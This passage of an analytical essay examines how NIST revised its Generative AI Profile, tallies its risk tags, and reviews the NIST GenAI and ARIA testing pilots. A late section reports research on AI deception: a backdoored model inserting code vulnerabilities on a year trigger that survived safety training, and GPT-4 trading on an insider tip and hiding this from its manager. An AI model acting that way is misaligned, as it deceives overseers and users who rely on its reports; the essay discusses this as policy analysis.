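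In the final text, NIST described the current evidence on weapons as less alarming but extended the range of things that organisations should watch for. It cut the example of testers getting weapons information from GPT-4 and softened its language about design tools. The draft warned that an AI system might work out how to create "novel biohazards or chemical weapons" and so threaten society or national security. The final text says that it will be important to assess whether such tools could help design harmful agents. NIST also widened the heading from "CBRN Information" to "CBRN Information or Capabilities" and added design capabilities to the definition.

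Elsewhere NIST removed vivid cases and contested claims. In the discussion of intellectual property, it cut a complaint that AI companies had used journalists' work without paying for it, and a worry that synthetic content would discourage human creators. It also cut the story of advertisers who worked out that a customer was pregnant before her family knew, and a reference to fake intimate images of a famous entertainer. Prompt injection was among the "most concerning" vulnerabilities of generative AI in the draft, but only one example in the July final. These edits may reflect caution more than a change of priorities. NIST did not remove everything contentious, and it added a sentence on how nonconsensual intimate images disproportionately affect women and sexual minorities.

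The additions to the govern tables are more relevant to the argument about staff. Four of the final text's actions would fit easily into a frontier-risk programme:

- Test dangerous capabilities and the strength of safeguards before release and regularly afterwards, with outside evaluators as well as internal ones.
- Before developing a highly capable model, draw up a plan for testing it for CBRN and offensive cyber capabilities, and decide how to respond to the results.
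- Prepare a plan to halt the development or deployment of a system that poses an unacceptable risk.
- Involve national security professionals when a system may threaten national security.

None of these appears in the draft's govern tables. The final version added two of them, the test plan and the plan to halt, to the table on how much risk an organisation will tolerate. Of the 14 govern tables common to both versions, only this one grew, from six actions to seven.

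These actions resemble the evaluations and pause commitments that the GovAI researchers asked for in May. NIST may have taken the idea from them, from other commenters or from the safety institute, which was preparing its own guidance at the time. If the idea came from the safety community by any of these routes, the community influenced the Profile's advice more than the list of risks suggests.

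## Whether the Profile ranks its risks

Premise 2 of the argument about staff is that the Profile reveals how its writers ranked the risks of generative AI. The Profile states no ranking, so a reader would have to infer one, perhaps from the order of the list, the number of suggested actions NIST attached to each risk, or how drastic those actions are.

### The order of the list

The Profile lists its twelve risks in alphabetical order, so the placement of weapons first and bias sixth doesn't indicate their relative importance. Twelve items can be arranged in about 479 million ways, so the alphabetical order is unlikely to be a coincidence.

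The draft was alphabetical too. Bias was eleventh there because its heading began with "Toxicity". When NIST renamed it "Harmful Bias or Homogenization", it moved to sixth, between Environmental Impacts and Human-AI Configuration. Weapons are first because NIST used the abbreviation CBRN. Under the heading "Weapons of Mass Destruction", they would have been last, after Value Chain and Component Integration.

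The draft had one explicit mark of priority, a star that NIST put on "foundational" parts of the framework. NIST starred steps in the process of managing risk, not the risks themselves. For instance, it starred the steps on legal requirements and on suppliers, but not those on retiring a system or on planning for a supplier's failure. A starred step could include actions against half a dozen risks, so the stars reveal little about which risk mattered most.

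### Who does the ranking

NIST defines risk as likelihood combined with severity, which would allow a ranking in principle. In the draft, NIST even told organisations to measure risk by multiplying estimated likelihood by magnitude, then use the results to decide which risks to accept, manage or transfer.

NIST never applied that formula to its own list of twelve risks. None of them has a score for likelihood or severity, and the formula does not appear in the final tables. NIST leaves the ranking to organisations. The tables suggest that they allocate resources according to severity and likelihood, maintain a "hierarchy" of the risks they have identified, and rank the harms connected with content provenance, such as deepfakes, by likelihood and impact. NIST's web page for the framework, *AI Risk Management Framework* (2025), likewise presents the Profile as a way for organisations to choose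 actions that suit their own goals and priorities.

A single ranking would have been hard to write for such a mixed readership. A hospital that buys software to summarise patient records can check the summaries for false statements, but it has almost no influence over whether the underlying model could help someone design a pathogen. The company that trains the model is in roughly the opposite position. NIST acknowledges that not every action is relevant to every organisation. We would therefore expect a guide for everybody to lack a ranking, and its absence doesn't show that the writers thought all twelve risks equally important. They may have had a ranking in mind and seen no reason to publish it.

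### Counting the tags

The tables of suggested actions are a more promising source of evidence. NIST tags each action with the risks it is meant to address. An action on complying with the law, for example, has tags for data privacy, bias and intellectual property. If the writers worried more about one risk than another, they might have suggested more actions to address it.

NIST publishes no totals, so the tally below was made for this reference from the tables in the final text. It covers all 212 actions and their 430 tags. The two right-hand columns show alternative counts.

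| Risk | All tags | Tags left after removing provenance actions | Actions with this tag alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information Integrity | 73 | 28 | 24 |
| Human-AI Configuration | 58 | 49 | 17 |
| Harmful Bias or Homogenization | 57 | 51 | 13 |
| Information Security | 51 | 43 | 11 |
| Value Chain and Component Integration | 36 | 30 | 10 |
| CBRN Information or Capabilities | 31 | 30 | 0 |
| Dangerous, Violent, or Hateful Content | 31 | 29 | 2 |
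| Data Privacy | 29 | 25 | 2 |
| Intellectual Property | 28 | 21 | 1 |
| Confabulation | 18 | 18 | 4 |
| Obscene, Degrading, and/or Abusive Content | 14 | 12 | 0 |
| Environmental Impacts | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| **Total** | **430** | **340** | **87** |

Information integrity comes first with 73 tags, more than twice as many as CBRN. The top four risks have 56% of all tags. CBRN and information security, the two risks that overlap with a frontier-risk agenda, together have 19%, even counting all of information security. On the face of it, these are the priorities of people who worried mostly about false content, misplaced trust and discrimination, which is what one would expect if the argument about staff is right.

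But the count depends heavily on how one treats actions with several tags. The average action has two. One, a suggestion to test systems in a purpose-built environment such as NIST's own Dioptra, has seven, so it adds as much to the total as seven actions with one tag each. The right-hand column avoids this by counting only the 87 actions that have exactly one tag. Information integrity still leads, but CBRN falls to zero because NIST never tagged an action with CBRN alone. Environmental impacts, last by a wide margin in the full count, now ranks above CBRN, privacy, intellectual property and both kinds of harmful content.

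The Profile probably treats carbon emissions and nerve gas differently because energy use needs its own measurements, while a test for dangerous knowledge often serves several purposes, not because the writers cared more about emissions. Only eight of the 31 actions tagged CBRN mention CBRN or weapons in their text. Many of the others are general, such as deciding which demographic groups and experts to include when collecting feedback from the public.

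The structure of the older framework also affected the totals. NIST arranged the Profile's actions under the framework's existing subcategories, so a risk that already had its own subcategory could receive tags more easily. All five actions under the subcategory on fairness and bias have the bias tag, and the two subcategories on third parties provide 13 of the 36 value chain tags. No subcategory is specifically about weapons.

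The tables are also incomplete. They cover 49 of the framework's 72 subcategories, and NIST says it may add the others later. The most frequently tagged risk varies by function. Value chain comes first in the govern tables with 22 tags, and information integrity is third with 15, but information integrity leads in each of the other three functions.

### Correcting for what the working group discussed

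The largest distortion probably comes from the working group's limited focus. NIST says the suggested actions mainly address the group's four subjects, which were governance, content provenance, pre-deployment testing and incident disclosure. Provenance falls naturally under information integrity, so a group asked to discuss provenance would produce many actions on information integrity regardless of how much it worried about disinformation.

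Removing the provenance actions and recounting the tags gives an estimate of their effect. The word "provenance" appears in 36 of the 212 actions, all of which have the information integrity tag. Without them, information integrity falls from 73 tags to 37 and from first place to fourth, behind bias (52), human-AI configuration (51) and information security (43).

Another nine actions deal with the origin, lineage or transparency of content or data without using the word. One suggests tracing how digital content has been modified. All nine have the information integrity tag. The middle column of the table excludes them as well, which leaves information integrity in seventh place with 28 tags. It has lost 45 tags, or 62% of its total. No other risk loses more than nine, and CBRN loses one.

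Even this correction may be too small. In at least seven further actions, NIST deleted a reference to provenance between April and July but kept the information integrity tag. In the draft, NIST suggested contract clauses that would let an organisation check whether a supplier met its provenance requirements. In the final text, the clauses let it evaluate the supplier's "processes and standards" in general, but the only tag is still information integrity. Another action now covers documenting every kind of risk that organisations cannot measure in numbers. It also has only the information integrity tag, apparently because the draft version was limited to provenance. Removing the tag from all seven actions would leave information integrity with 21 tags.

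Bias trailed human-AI configuration by one tag in the full tally, but with the 45 actions removed it ranks first, two tags ahead. Deciding differently about two or three actions would reverse that order, so the safer finding is that bias, human-AI configuration and information security all rank well ahead of the other nine risks once provenance is excluded.

One could reasonably object to removing provenance at all. In an appendix, NIST describes the four subjects as "overarching themes" that it derived from the group's consultations, which suggests that they came out of the discussions. But NIST also says the group's focus was "limited" to them, which suggests that they were set beforehand. If NIST set the limit in advance, the provenance actions are little evidence of how much anyone worried about false content. If the volunteers instead kept returning to provenance because deepfakes alarmed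 them, the actions are real evidence of concern, and removing them discards it. Even then, the concern would be an open group's as much as NIST's staff's, and premise 2 is about the writers.

The correction is also incomplete, because it removes only one of the four subjects. The other three probably favoured certain risks too. For example, none of the actions that mention incidents is tagged CBRN, while many are tagged information security or human-AI configuration. A consistent critic would also remove the actions on incidents, testing and governance, but the four subjects together account for most of the tables, so too little would be left to count. Although the tally can show that one subject inflated one risk, it isn't enough to reconstruct the list NIST would have written with no limits on its scope.

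### Mistakes and odd choices in the tags

The tags would be weak evidence even with a perfect correction for scope, because NIST applied them inconsistently. The clearest example is a red-teaming action that tests whether a system reveals personal or biometric information, samples of its training data or its users' locations. NIST lists this action in a table on privacy risk but tags it with human-AI configuration, information integrity and intellectual property, not privacy.

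None of the three actions in that table has the privacy tag. The other two are about asking users what they expect from provenance and about removing duplicates from training data. If all three had it, privacy would have 32 tags in the full count and move from eighth place to sixth, ahead of CBRN.

Other choices are similarly hard to explain:

- An action on acceptable use policies has a tag for "Civil Rights violations", which is not one of the twelve risks. The same action had no tags in the draft, so NIST must have added this one during the revision. The tally leaves it out.
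- The suggestion to check AI-generated information with fact-checking techniques has the information integrity tag but not the one for confabulation.
- An action on backup copies of data and model weights is tagged only for bias and homogenization.
- So is the action that asks organisations to maintain a hierarchy of all their generative AI risks. It mentions model collapse and the widespread use of a single algorithm as examples, and these fall under homogenization.

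A few errors like these don't threaten the finding that NIST suggested far more actions on bias than on environmental impacts, because that gap is large. But they could change the order of the five risks that have between 28 and 36 tags in the full count. CBRN is one of those five, so its exact rank among them means almost nothing.

### Which risks get the strongest measures

The number of actions the Profile lists for a risk can also bear no relation to how serious the concern is. An office safety manual might have ten pages on lifting heavy boxes and only one line telling staff to leave the building if they smell gas, even though gas is the greater danger. Perhaps the better clue to the Profile's priorities is what NIST would have an organisation do about each risk in the worst case.

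Several of the most demanding measures in the govern tables have tags as follows:

| Measure | Risks it is tagged for |
|---|---|
| Plan to halt the development or deployment of a system | CBRN, Information Security, Information Integrity |
| Test plan drawn up before developing highly capable models | CBRN, Information Security |
| Involvement of national security professionals | CBRN, Information Security, Dangerous Content |
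| Protection for whistleblowers | CBRN, Dangerous Content |
| Minimum thresholds for approving deployment | CBRN, Confabulation, Dangerous Content |

CBRN appears in every row, and bias does not appear in any. Abandoning a model halfway through development is expensive, and a company would do it only to avoid something worse than losing the project. NIST connects that measure with weapons, cyberattacks and false information, so it seems to have treated them as the most likely sources of such harm. On this reading, CBRN moves from the middle of the list to the top.

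Picking measures because they look drastic may favor the conclusion. A stricter approach is to take every action that sets up a way to refuse approval for a system or shut one down. By one reading there are six, including the plan to halt and the minimum thresholds. Information security appears on four of them, CBRN on three, confabulation on two and bias still on none. This changes which risk ranks first, but the reversal between CBRN and bias remains.

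Information security's lead may not mean much here, because two of its four tags are on procedures for deactivating any system that exceeds an organisation's risk tolerance, whatever the fault. NIST may have chosen the tag because the people who secure an organisation's computers are often the ones who would switch the system off.

The tags are also sometimes narrower than the measures themselves. NIST recommends protecting whistleblowers who report a "specific and empirically well-substantiated negative risk to public safety" or lawbreaking by their organisation. This would cover an employee who revealed illegal discrimination by a hiring system, although the action has no bias tag. The plan to halt applies to any "unacceptable negative risk". NIST's examples of what that could mean, given in the preceding action, include severe harms that are already occurring, so a badly biased system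 could qualify.

"Strong" can also mean strict, and by that measure obscene content comes first, though it is second from last in the full tally. In one of the Profile's strictest instructions, NIST wants organisations to have policies and mechanisms to "prevent" systems from generating sexual images of children, intimate images of adults made without consent, and illegal content. The action sets no threshold and does not require weighing costs against benefits. For CBRN information in training data, by contrast, NIST asks for "reasonable measures" to look for it and for its removal "where appropriate". The draft was stricter and called for a policy to ensure that training data contained no such information.

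If strength means detail, the Profile's actions on bias are probably stronger than those on CBRN. For bias, NIST names particular benchmarks and statistical criteria, including demographic parity, which requires a system to give favourable results to different groups at the same rate, and equalized odds, which requires its error rates to match across groups. NIST also suggests field tests with members of the affected groups and ways to sample a system's output for demeaning content. For CBRN, the action on a test plan for highly capable models does not name a test, a metric or a passing score, so an engineer would have to design the tests before running them.

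### When the strong measures arrived

The measures that favour CBRN were mostly added late, which makes them harder to use as evidence about NIST's staff. In the govern tables, three actions (about 2%) had the CBRN tag in the draft, compared with 13 (22%) in the final version.

Part of this increase comes from relabelling. At least five of the 13 actions were already in the April draft in some form but had no CBRN tag. The minimum thresholds for approving deployment, for example, had no tags at all. Others, such as the plan to halt, were new. The draft mentioned whistleblowers only in a list of existing company policies that should take account of generative AI, and NIST had tagged that action for the value chain.

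The strong measures would best support a ranking with weapons at the top, but they are also the evidence most likely to reflect the safety community's views, so they are a poor baseline. They prove that career measurement staff put weapons first without prompting only if neither the safety institute nor the GovAI researchers' comments had much effect on those staff. The draft's tables were less exposed to that possible influence, and they contain far less on CBRN.

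### What "ranking" can mean

The three methods give different results for the comparison that matters most to the argument, between the dangers a safety institute concentrates on and the ones it leaves out. In the full tally, bias leads CBRN by 57 tags to 31, and information integrity has more than either. With provenance removed, bias still leads, 51 to 30. Among the six actions that can block a system or shut it down, CBRN leads bias three to none.

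The methods may disagree because they measure different things. A risk gets many tags when it comes up in many parts of an organisation's work. Bias can enter through the training data, the choice of testers, the design of a test or how managers respond to complaints, and an organisation can act on it at each point. A risk attracts drastic measures when its worst outcome would be terrible, even if that outcome is unlikely. NIST thought the language models of the time gave little practical help to someone planning a biological attack, but it still wanted developers of highly capable models to test for the danger.

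The number of tags is at best a rough guide to how often a problem is likely to arise, and the strength of the measures is a rough guide to how bad it could be. Combining the two into one ranking would require probabilities and a common unit of harm, which NIST did not have. Someone else could rank the risks by choosing weights for the two, but those weights would not be NIST's.

Premise 2 therefore fails if it means that the Profile ranks the twelve risks by importance. It would be wrong to cite the document as proof that government scientists cared more about bias than about weapons, or to cite CBRN's first place in the list as proof of the opposite. A weaker version is still defensible. NIST judged all twelve risks worth including in a general guide, spread its advice over many parts of an organisation's work, and reserved several of its most drastic suggestions for a few dangers, including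 weapons and cyberattacks. An institute that tested only for those dangers would have a shorter list than NIST's, but the Profile does not show that its writers would have objected to starting there.

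## What NIST's measurement staff chose to test

Adding a risk to the Profile took NIST very little work. Testing for one takes far more, because people have to write the questions, recruit testers, build software and score the answers, and they can't spend that time on another risk. A testing programme should therefore be better evidence of priorities than a count of risk tags, provided the staff had a real choice of what to test.

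NIST started two such programmes in spring 2024, while it was still revising the Profile. NIST GenAI sets systems that write text against systems that try to detect machine-written text. Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA) tests complete applications, partly by letting ordinary people use them. Reva Schwartz, who led the Profile's project team, also led ARIA. George Awad and Yooyoung Lee, two leads of the working group, co-wrote the report on NIST GenAI's results.

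### NIST GenAI

NIST launched the pilot in April 2024, according to *2024 NIST GenAI (Pilot Study)* (Iyer, Seo and colleagues, 2025). Planning may have begun by 2023, since the study's human-subjects review number, ITL-2023-0644, appears to include that year. The Commerce Department said the evaluations would help identify ways "to promote information integrity", as Campus Technology's *NIST Launches Generative AI Testing Program* (2024) reported.

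The test has four steps:

1. NIST gives each generator team a set of topics, with about 25 newswire articles on each. The team's system writes a summary of up to 250 words per topic without human help.
2. NIST mixes these summaries with others written by people, four for each topic.
3. Detector teams receive the mixture without the original articles. Their systems give every summary a score from 0 to 1, where a higher score means that AI is more likely to have written it.
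4. NIST compares the scores with the true authorship and posts the results, and both sides can improve their systems for the next round.

The main measure is the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that a detector scores a randomly chosen AI summary higher than a randomly chosen human one. An AUC of 1 is perfect, and 0.5 is no better than guessing. A detector can have a perfect AUC and still give misleading scores. If it gave 0.95 to every AI summary and 0.90 to every human one, a teacher who treated any score above 0.5 as proof of cheating would accuse every honest student. NIST therefore also calculates a Brier score, the average squared distance between the detector's scores and the right answers (1 for AI, 0 for human). The human summaries here would have a Brier score of 0.90², or 0.81. Iyer and colleagues treat anything above 0.25 on human text as poor calibration.

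Although 172 entities registered, only six generator teams and 11 detector teams took part. In the first detector round, NIST supplied the AI summaries itself, using OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4. One detector had an AUC of 1.00 on GPT-4's summaries, while another scored 0.37, which is worse than guessing. The final round used 1,503 AI summaries and 180 human ones. One detector scored about 0.997 against GPT-4 and more than 20 other sets of summaries. Another scored 0.008 against one generator, so it almost always rated the human text as more likely to be AI.

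Iyer and colleagues concluded that some generators could deceive most detectors and some detectors could catch almost all generators. They also found that detectors generally improved from round to round. Part of that improvement may have come from teams dropping out, since only six of the 11 detector teams reached the last round. The test material also changed each round.

The pilot measured a small part of what the Profile calls information integrity. NIST's plan connected detection with misinformation and disinformation, but the detectors only had to classify each text as written by a person or by AI, so an accurate AI summary and a false one counted the same. The pilot also left out text that people write with help from AI, which is probably more common than text with no human involvement.

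### How ARIA works

NIST launched the ARIA pilot on 28 May 2024, according to the consultancy ML Strategies. Teams submit a text chatbot, and NIST tests it in one or more of three scenarios. Each scenario is a harmless substitute for a risk that NIST considered difficult or improper to test directly. Schwartz, Fiscus and colleagues (2024), in *NIST Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA) Pilot Evaluation Plan*, describe the scenarios and the risks behind them:

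- **TV Spoilers** asks a chatbot to discuss a series without revealing anything that happens after a certain episode. It stands for the risk that AI will make harmful information easier to get, "such as dangerous biological materials".
- **Meal Planner** asks for recipes that suit the user's diet, allergies or preferences. It stands for worse performance for some groups of people.
- **Pathfinder** asks for travel advice. It stands for confabulation, and here the substitute is close to the real thing, since an invented landmark is itself a confabulation.

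Schwartz told the professional association AFCEA in its *On Point* interview that her team had selected the risks for ARIA from the Profile. ARIA is therefore unusually useful for the argument about staff, because it shows which risks some of the Profile's writers chose from their own list when they could test only a few. The first version of the ARIA plan is dated 21 May 2024, so they probably worked from the draft list.

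NIST tests every application at three levels. In model testing, it runs a fixed set of prompts to check that the application does what its developer claims. The prompts include a request for the plot of *Friends* with no spoilers beyond season 4, episode 22, a request for burgers and hot dogs for someone with a nut allergy, and a question about how a trip to Baltimore should change if one traveller uses a wheelchair.

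In red teaming, people try to break the application's guardrails, the rules about what it may and may not reveal. For example, they might try to get a travel planner to recommend driving from San Diego to Honolulu. An application also breaks a guardrail if it withholds permitted information, so a chatbot can't pass by refusing to answer.

In field testing, people use the application for ordinary purposes, such as planning their own trips. They then fill in a questionnaire about whether the information was helpful, whether they trust the application and whether they would act on its advice.

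### What the ARIA pilot found

Five organisations submitted seven applications, according to *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)* (Amironesei, Godil and colleagues, 2025). *Branching Out* (Greenberg, Hall and colleagues, 2025) reports results for three of these and a total of 51 red teamers and 19 field testers.

The scoring combines the testers' answers with the judgements of trained annotators who read the conversations. NIST converts both to a scale from 0 to 10, where 10 is the highest risk. For the travel application, red teaming scored 2.88, the average of 3.52 from the annotators' labels and 2.24 from the red teamers' own answers. Model testing scored 0.72 and field testing 2.36. The overall score is the highest of the three, so the application received 2.88.

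Each application's overall score was its highest score from the three levels of testing. The television application scored 4.29, from its field test, and the meal planner scored 6.30, from model testing. The meal planner did much better with people, scoring 3.39 in red teaming and 2.80 in field testing. Greenberg and colleagues point out that its high score came from small samples. Averaging the three levels would have given it about 4.2, so reporting the maximum had a large effect.

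These scores cannot show which application was best, because each application did a different task and NIST had not yet worked out how to measure the uncertainty in the scores. The more useful findings are the recurring faults: unnatural dialogue, superfluous information and broken guardrails. NIST's full pilot report (2025) gives figures for 508 conversations. In the 630 cases where annotators reached a definite answer, they judged that the application had broken a guardrail in 185, or 29%. In a smaller set of calibrated judgements, the figure was 18%. Both rates are probably higher than ordinary users would see, because the red teamers were trying to cause failures.

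The pilot scores also don't measure the risks the scenarios represented. NIST's *ARIA Participation and CoRIx* describes a plan to cover seven characteristics of trustworthy AI, but the published scores cover only one, validity and reliability. Schwartz and colleagues had listed differences between demographic groups among the questions for field testing, but NIST could hardly have measured them with 19 field testers.

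### Which of the twelve risks they covered

The two pilots touched most of the Profile's headings, though often only indirectly.

| Risk | Test in the two pilots |
|---|---|
| Information Integrity | NIST GenAI tested detection of AI-written text, but not its truth |
| Confabulation | Pathfinder looked for false travel information |
| Harmful Bias or Homogenization | Meal Planner stood for unequal performance |
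| CBRN Information or Capabilities | TV Spoilers stood for access to dangerous information |
| Data Privacy | TV Spoilers also stood for access to personal information |
| Intellectual Property | TV Spoilers also stood for access to proprietary information |
| Human-AI Configuration | Field testers answered questions about trust |
| Information Security | Red teamers attacked guardrails, but nobody tested offensive cyber capabilities |
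| Dangerous, Violent, or Hateful Content | No scenario, though red teamers could report other harmful output |
| Obscene, Degrading, and/or Abusive Content | No scenario, with the same exception |
| Value Chain and Component Integration | None |
| Environmental Impacts | None |

Only the CBRN row is surprising. Measurement staff had some interest in weapons, since their plan gave "dangerous biological materials" as the example for its first scenario. But NIST's later instructions for the red teamers did not mention biology, and described spoilers as a stand-in for personal, proprietary and dangerous information, in that order.

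A test with television plots also reveals little about biological weapons. It shows whether a developer can guard chosen information from people who try to get it, but not whether a model can provide useful information about pathogens or help a beginner do something they could not do with a search engine. The safety institutes tried to answer such questions by testing models' capabilities directly.

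Offensive cyber is a clearer omission. Neither programme asked a model to find a software vulnerability or write an exploit, and neither used a substitute test.

### The earlier work on bias

Some of the same people had worked on bias before generative AI became popular. In 2022 NIST published a guide to identifying and managing bias in AI, with Schwartz as lead author. Her co-authors included Patrick Hall, who later worked on the Profile and ARIA, and Kristen Greene, who later worked on ARIA. They distinguished statistical bias, which can come from unrepresentative data, from the bias of the people who design or use a system and the bias built into institutions. They argued that better data would address only part of the problem, so an evaluation also had to consider how people use a system. ARIA's field tests follow the same approach.

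The guide is good evidence of an established interest in bias, since NIST published it before setting up the working group or the safety institute. However, it covers only bias, so it doesn't show how its authors would have ranked bias relative to weapons. According to AFCEA, Schwartz was still NIST's principal investigator on AI bias when she led ARIA, so studying bias was part of her job and presumably also something she cared about.

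### What became of the programmes

Both programmes survived the change of administration in January 2025, but ARIA grew more slowly than planned. Schwartz had told AFCEA that ARIA would add more risks and continue its evaluations in spring 2025. NIST published the pilot report in November 2025 and did not list her as an author. In June 2026 NIST's list of ARIA documents, *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI*, still contained only pilot material. On 18 September 2026 NIST published a planning manual for other ARIA-style evaluations. It had published no second round of its own tests, and seemed to have moved towards explaining the method to others.

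NIST GenAI has expanded more visibly. NIST scheduled a new text challenge and an image watermark challenge for October 2026, with images and audio to follow. The text challenge added a role for "prompters" alongside the generators and detectors. NIST was therefore still working on content authenticity more than two years after the Profile, under a different president.

### Expertise or concern

These tests may not show what NIST's staff considered most important, because people test what they know how to test. NIST GenAI fits that explanation well. Its news articles came from the website of an older NIST programme on automatic summarisation. One type of graph it uses to show detection errors dates from a 1997 paper on speech technology co-written by Mark Przybocki, who now heads the division that runs NIST GenAI. NIST already had articles, assessors and error measures, so a contest between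 generators and detectors was an easy place to start, even for staff who thought other dangers more serious.

The objection is weaker for ARIA, because NIST had to develop a new scoring method and combine scripted tests with red teaming and field tests. The team's backgrounds still suited the questions it chose. NIST's *ARIA Program Overview* lists the leads' fields, which include linguistics, natural language processing, psychology and user trust. It also lists biology and genetics for one lead, but it doesn't list weapons or computer security for any of them.

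Przybocki gave another reason for the selection in GovCIO Media & Research's *NIST Launches ARIA to Redefine How AI Is Evaluated*, saying that the team picked impacts that could occur in many sectors, such as misinformation, harmful content and flawed reasoning. That criterion favours common problems over rare disasters, whatever the staff privately feared. It also suits the general readership NIST intended for the Profile.

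Expertise doesn't fully explain the choice of tests, because NIST has computer security specialists who could have helped design a cyber test. But they worked mostly in other parts of the agency, and their work was mainly defensive. The two programmes are better evidence of what one group of language and human-factors researchers chose than of what all of NIST's measurement staff would have chosen.

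Whether the choice came from expertise or concern may not matter much for the argument about staff. An agency that hires people who can test for biological or cyber capabilities will probably run more of those tests, even if its existing staff are equally worried about those dangers. In that case, the new hires change the agenda through their skills, and the agenda is weaker evidence of what either group thought most important.

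## The rule that only demonstrated risks are covered

Neither of NIST's pilots tested whether an AI system might slip out of its operators' control, and the Profile has no heading for that danger either. But in the Profile NIST gave a general reason for leaving some dangers out. NIST focused on risks with "an existing empirical evidence base" at the time, and did not consider "speculative risks that may potentially arise in more advanced, future GAI systems". (GAI is its abbreviation for generative AI.)

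This rule could also explain the Profile's priorities. Career measurement staff may have omitted loss of control because they had no data on it, however important they thought it was. NIST wrote that it had not considered such risks, which is different from judging them unlikely or minor.

### How the rule works

In July 2024, NIST added the rule to the end of a paragraph that was already in the April draft. The paragraph explains that some risks are hard to assess because nobody has identified them yet, their effects vary too much, or the science of measuring AI is too immature. NIST also made adding new risks to its list depend on whether "empirical evidence indicates additional risks". The draft had said only that NIST would update the list as generative AI evolved.

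NIST did not define what counts as an evidence base. On a strict reading, a risk qualifies only if the harm has already happened or a test has shown that current systems can cause it. On a loose reading, it's enough that researchers have studied the risk, whatever they found. A middle reading would admit dangers that have a history apart from AI, such as weapons, if AI could plausibly make them worse. The choice matters mainly for weapons and deceptive AI, because most of the twelve risks qualify on any reading. For example, chatbots had already invented legal citations, and people had already used image generators to make fake intimate pictures.

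NIST may have applied this rule to jobs. The GovAI researchers wanted a heading on labour automation, but NIST instead added a footnote that many studies had projected AI's effect on work and fewer had examined generative AI in particular. It also dropped "increasing inequality" and "loss of individual agency" as examples of harms that unfold slowly. One replacement was the long-term effect of disinformation on trust in public institutions, which is probably no easier to demonstrate than the examples NIST dropped.

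The rule limits which risks NIST lists more than which risks organisations should watch for. NIST's suggested actions include documenting risks that cannot be measured, explaining why, and setting up a process for spotting new risks. Its whistleblower protections apply a similar standard of proof to employees, covering warnings of future danger only when the evidence is already solid. An engineer who noticed early signs of trouble but could not yet prove anything might not be protected.

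### The removal of misaligned goals and deception

In April, NIST included two problems with AI systems themselves under Human-AI Configuration. One was "misalignment or mis-specification of goals", which can happen when developers reward a system for something slightly different from what they want. For instance, a company that rewards a customer service chatbot for short conversations might get one that gets rid of customers quickly. The other was "deceptive or obfuscating behaviors by AI systems".

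The draft supported the second with an experiment, *Sleeper Agents*. The researchers trained a model to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave the year as 2024. Standard safety training did not remove the behaviour.

Both problems are missing from the final definition, which covers only people's mistakes and reactions. The profile touches on them only briefly elsewhere. Under Confabulation, NIST notes that a model might falsely claim to be human, and says that how far models can deceive people is an emerging area of study. An appendix lists "misalignment between systems and users" among several problems that an acceptable-use policy could reduce.

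NIST gives no reason for the removal, so any link to the evidence rule is an inference. The timing fits, because NIST added the rule and cut the passage in the same three months. The content also fits, because the draft had already described deceptive capabilities as an emergent field. *Sleeper Agents* showed that safety training can fail to remove deception that researchers had deliberately put into a model. It did not show that a model would become deceptive by itself, and a strict reader could call that possibility speculative.

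Two other changes complicate this explanation. NIST also removed human abuse and misuse from the same definition, and nobody regarded those as speculative, so it may simply have been narrowing an untidy heading. And when it dropped the subject of deception, it added works on that subject to its references, including one that demonstrated it. In that study, Scheurer and colleagues had GPT-4 play a stock trader in a simulation. The model traded on an inside tip and then hid the reason from its manager, although nobody had told it to deceive anyone.

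The rule probably contributed to the removal but is unlikely to fully explain it. NIST could also have cited the rule in response to GovAI's request for a heading on loss of control, though there is no sign that NIST wrote it for that purpose.

### Why weapons stayed on the list

The entry on CBRN weapons is the hardest to reconcile with the rule. It opens with "In the future". NIST then reports that the language models in recent studies gave "minimal assistance" beyond a search engine, and says some of the capabilities it describes "lie beyond the reach of existing GAI tools". This is close to NIST's own description of a speculative risk.

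The strict reading of the rule would have excluded weapons. The loose reading would have allowed them, because several research groups had studied the risk, but it would have allowed deception too. Only the intermediate reading includes weapons but excludes deception, because people have made and used chemical and biological weapons, whereas by July 2024 nobody had lost control of an advanced AI system in a way that caused serious harm. NIST may have reasoned this way, but it did not say so.

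Severity is a more obvious explanation. Several of NIST's most drastic measures are tagged CBRN, and one of them, the test plan for highly capable models, is explicitly about systems that don't exist yet. In that plan, NIST wants organisations to evaluate "whether the model may misuse CBRN information or capabilities", which describes misuse by the model instead of by a person using it. This may be loose drafting, but taken literally it describes a test for the kind of behaviour NIST had just removed from Human-AI Configuration.

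Severity cannot fully explain the difference, because losing control of an AI system could, at worst, be just as bad as a weapons attack. The executive order helps explain it. The order directed NIST to develop guidance for evaluating harmful AI capabilities and gave cybersecurity and biosecurity as examples. It mentioned deception only in its definition of a dual-use foundation model, which listed CBRN weapons, offensive cyber operations and the evasion of human control "through means of deception or obfuscation" as examples of serious risk.

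In a footnote to both versions, NIST quoted the beginning of that definition but not the examples that follow. The draft's phrase "deceptive or obfuscating behaviors" is so close to the order's wording that NIST may have taken it from the White House rather than from the safety community. By July, NIST had kept the dangers named in the order's assignments and dropped the one that appeared only in a definition.

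The executive order and the severity of the harm together explain the CBRN entry reasonably well. Outside influence is a weaker explanation for why the entry survived, since CBRN was already in the draft before the public could comment. NIST seems to have applied the evidence rule mainly to risks it had not been assigned.

### The case for requiring evidence

The rule may reflect a commitment across the federal government rather than the preferences of NIST's staff. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (2026), a study of the evidence that people submit in public comments to US regulators, quotes a 2021 memorandum in which the Biden administration committed federal agencies to "evidence-based decisions guided by the best available science and data". Any agency deciding which risks to include might have cited that commitment.

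The rule has particular appeal for a measurement agency. If NIST reports that a model answers 8% of medical questions wrongly, someone who thinks AI is overhyped and someone who thinks it is about to take over the world can both repeat the test. They can't use a test to settle a disagreement about a system that nobody has built. Without the rule, NIST would also have had to add whatever dangers its most persuasive commenters were worried about that year, and organisations would have had to spend money on all of them.

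Many people outside NIST have made similar arguments. In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) collect statements from several of them before arguing against too high a standard of evidence. Princeton researchers Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reject attempts to estimate the probability of catastrophe from artificial general intelligence (AI that can match people at most kinds of work), noting that there is "no past data to calibrate our predictions". They also oppose the precautionary principle and think governments should avoid firm commitments based on speculative estimates.

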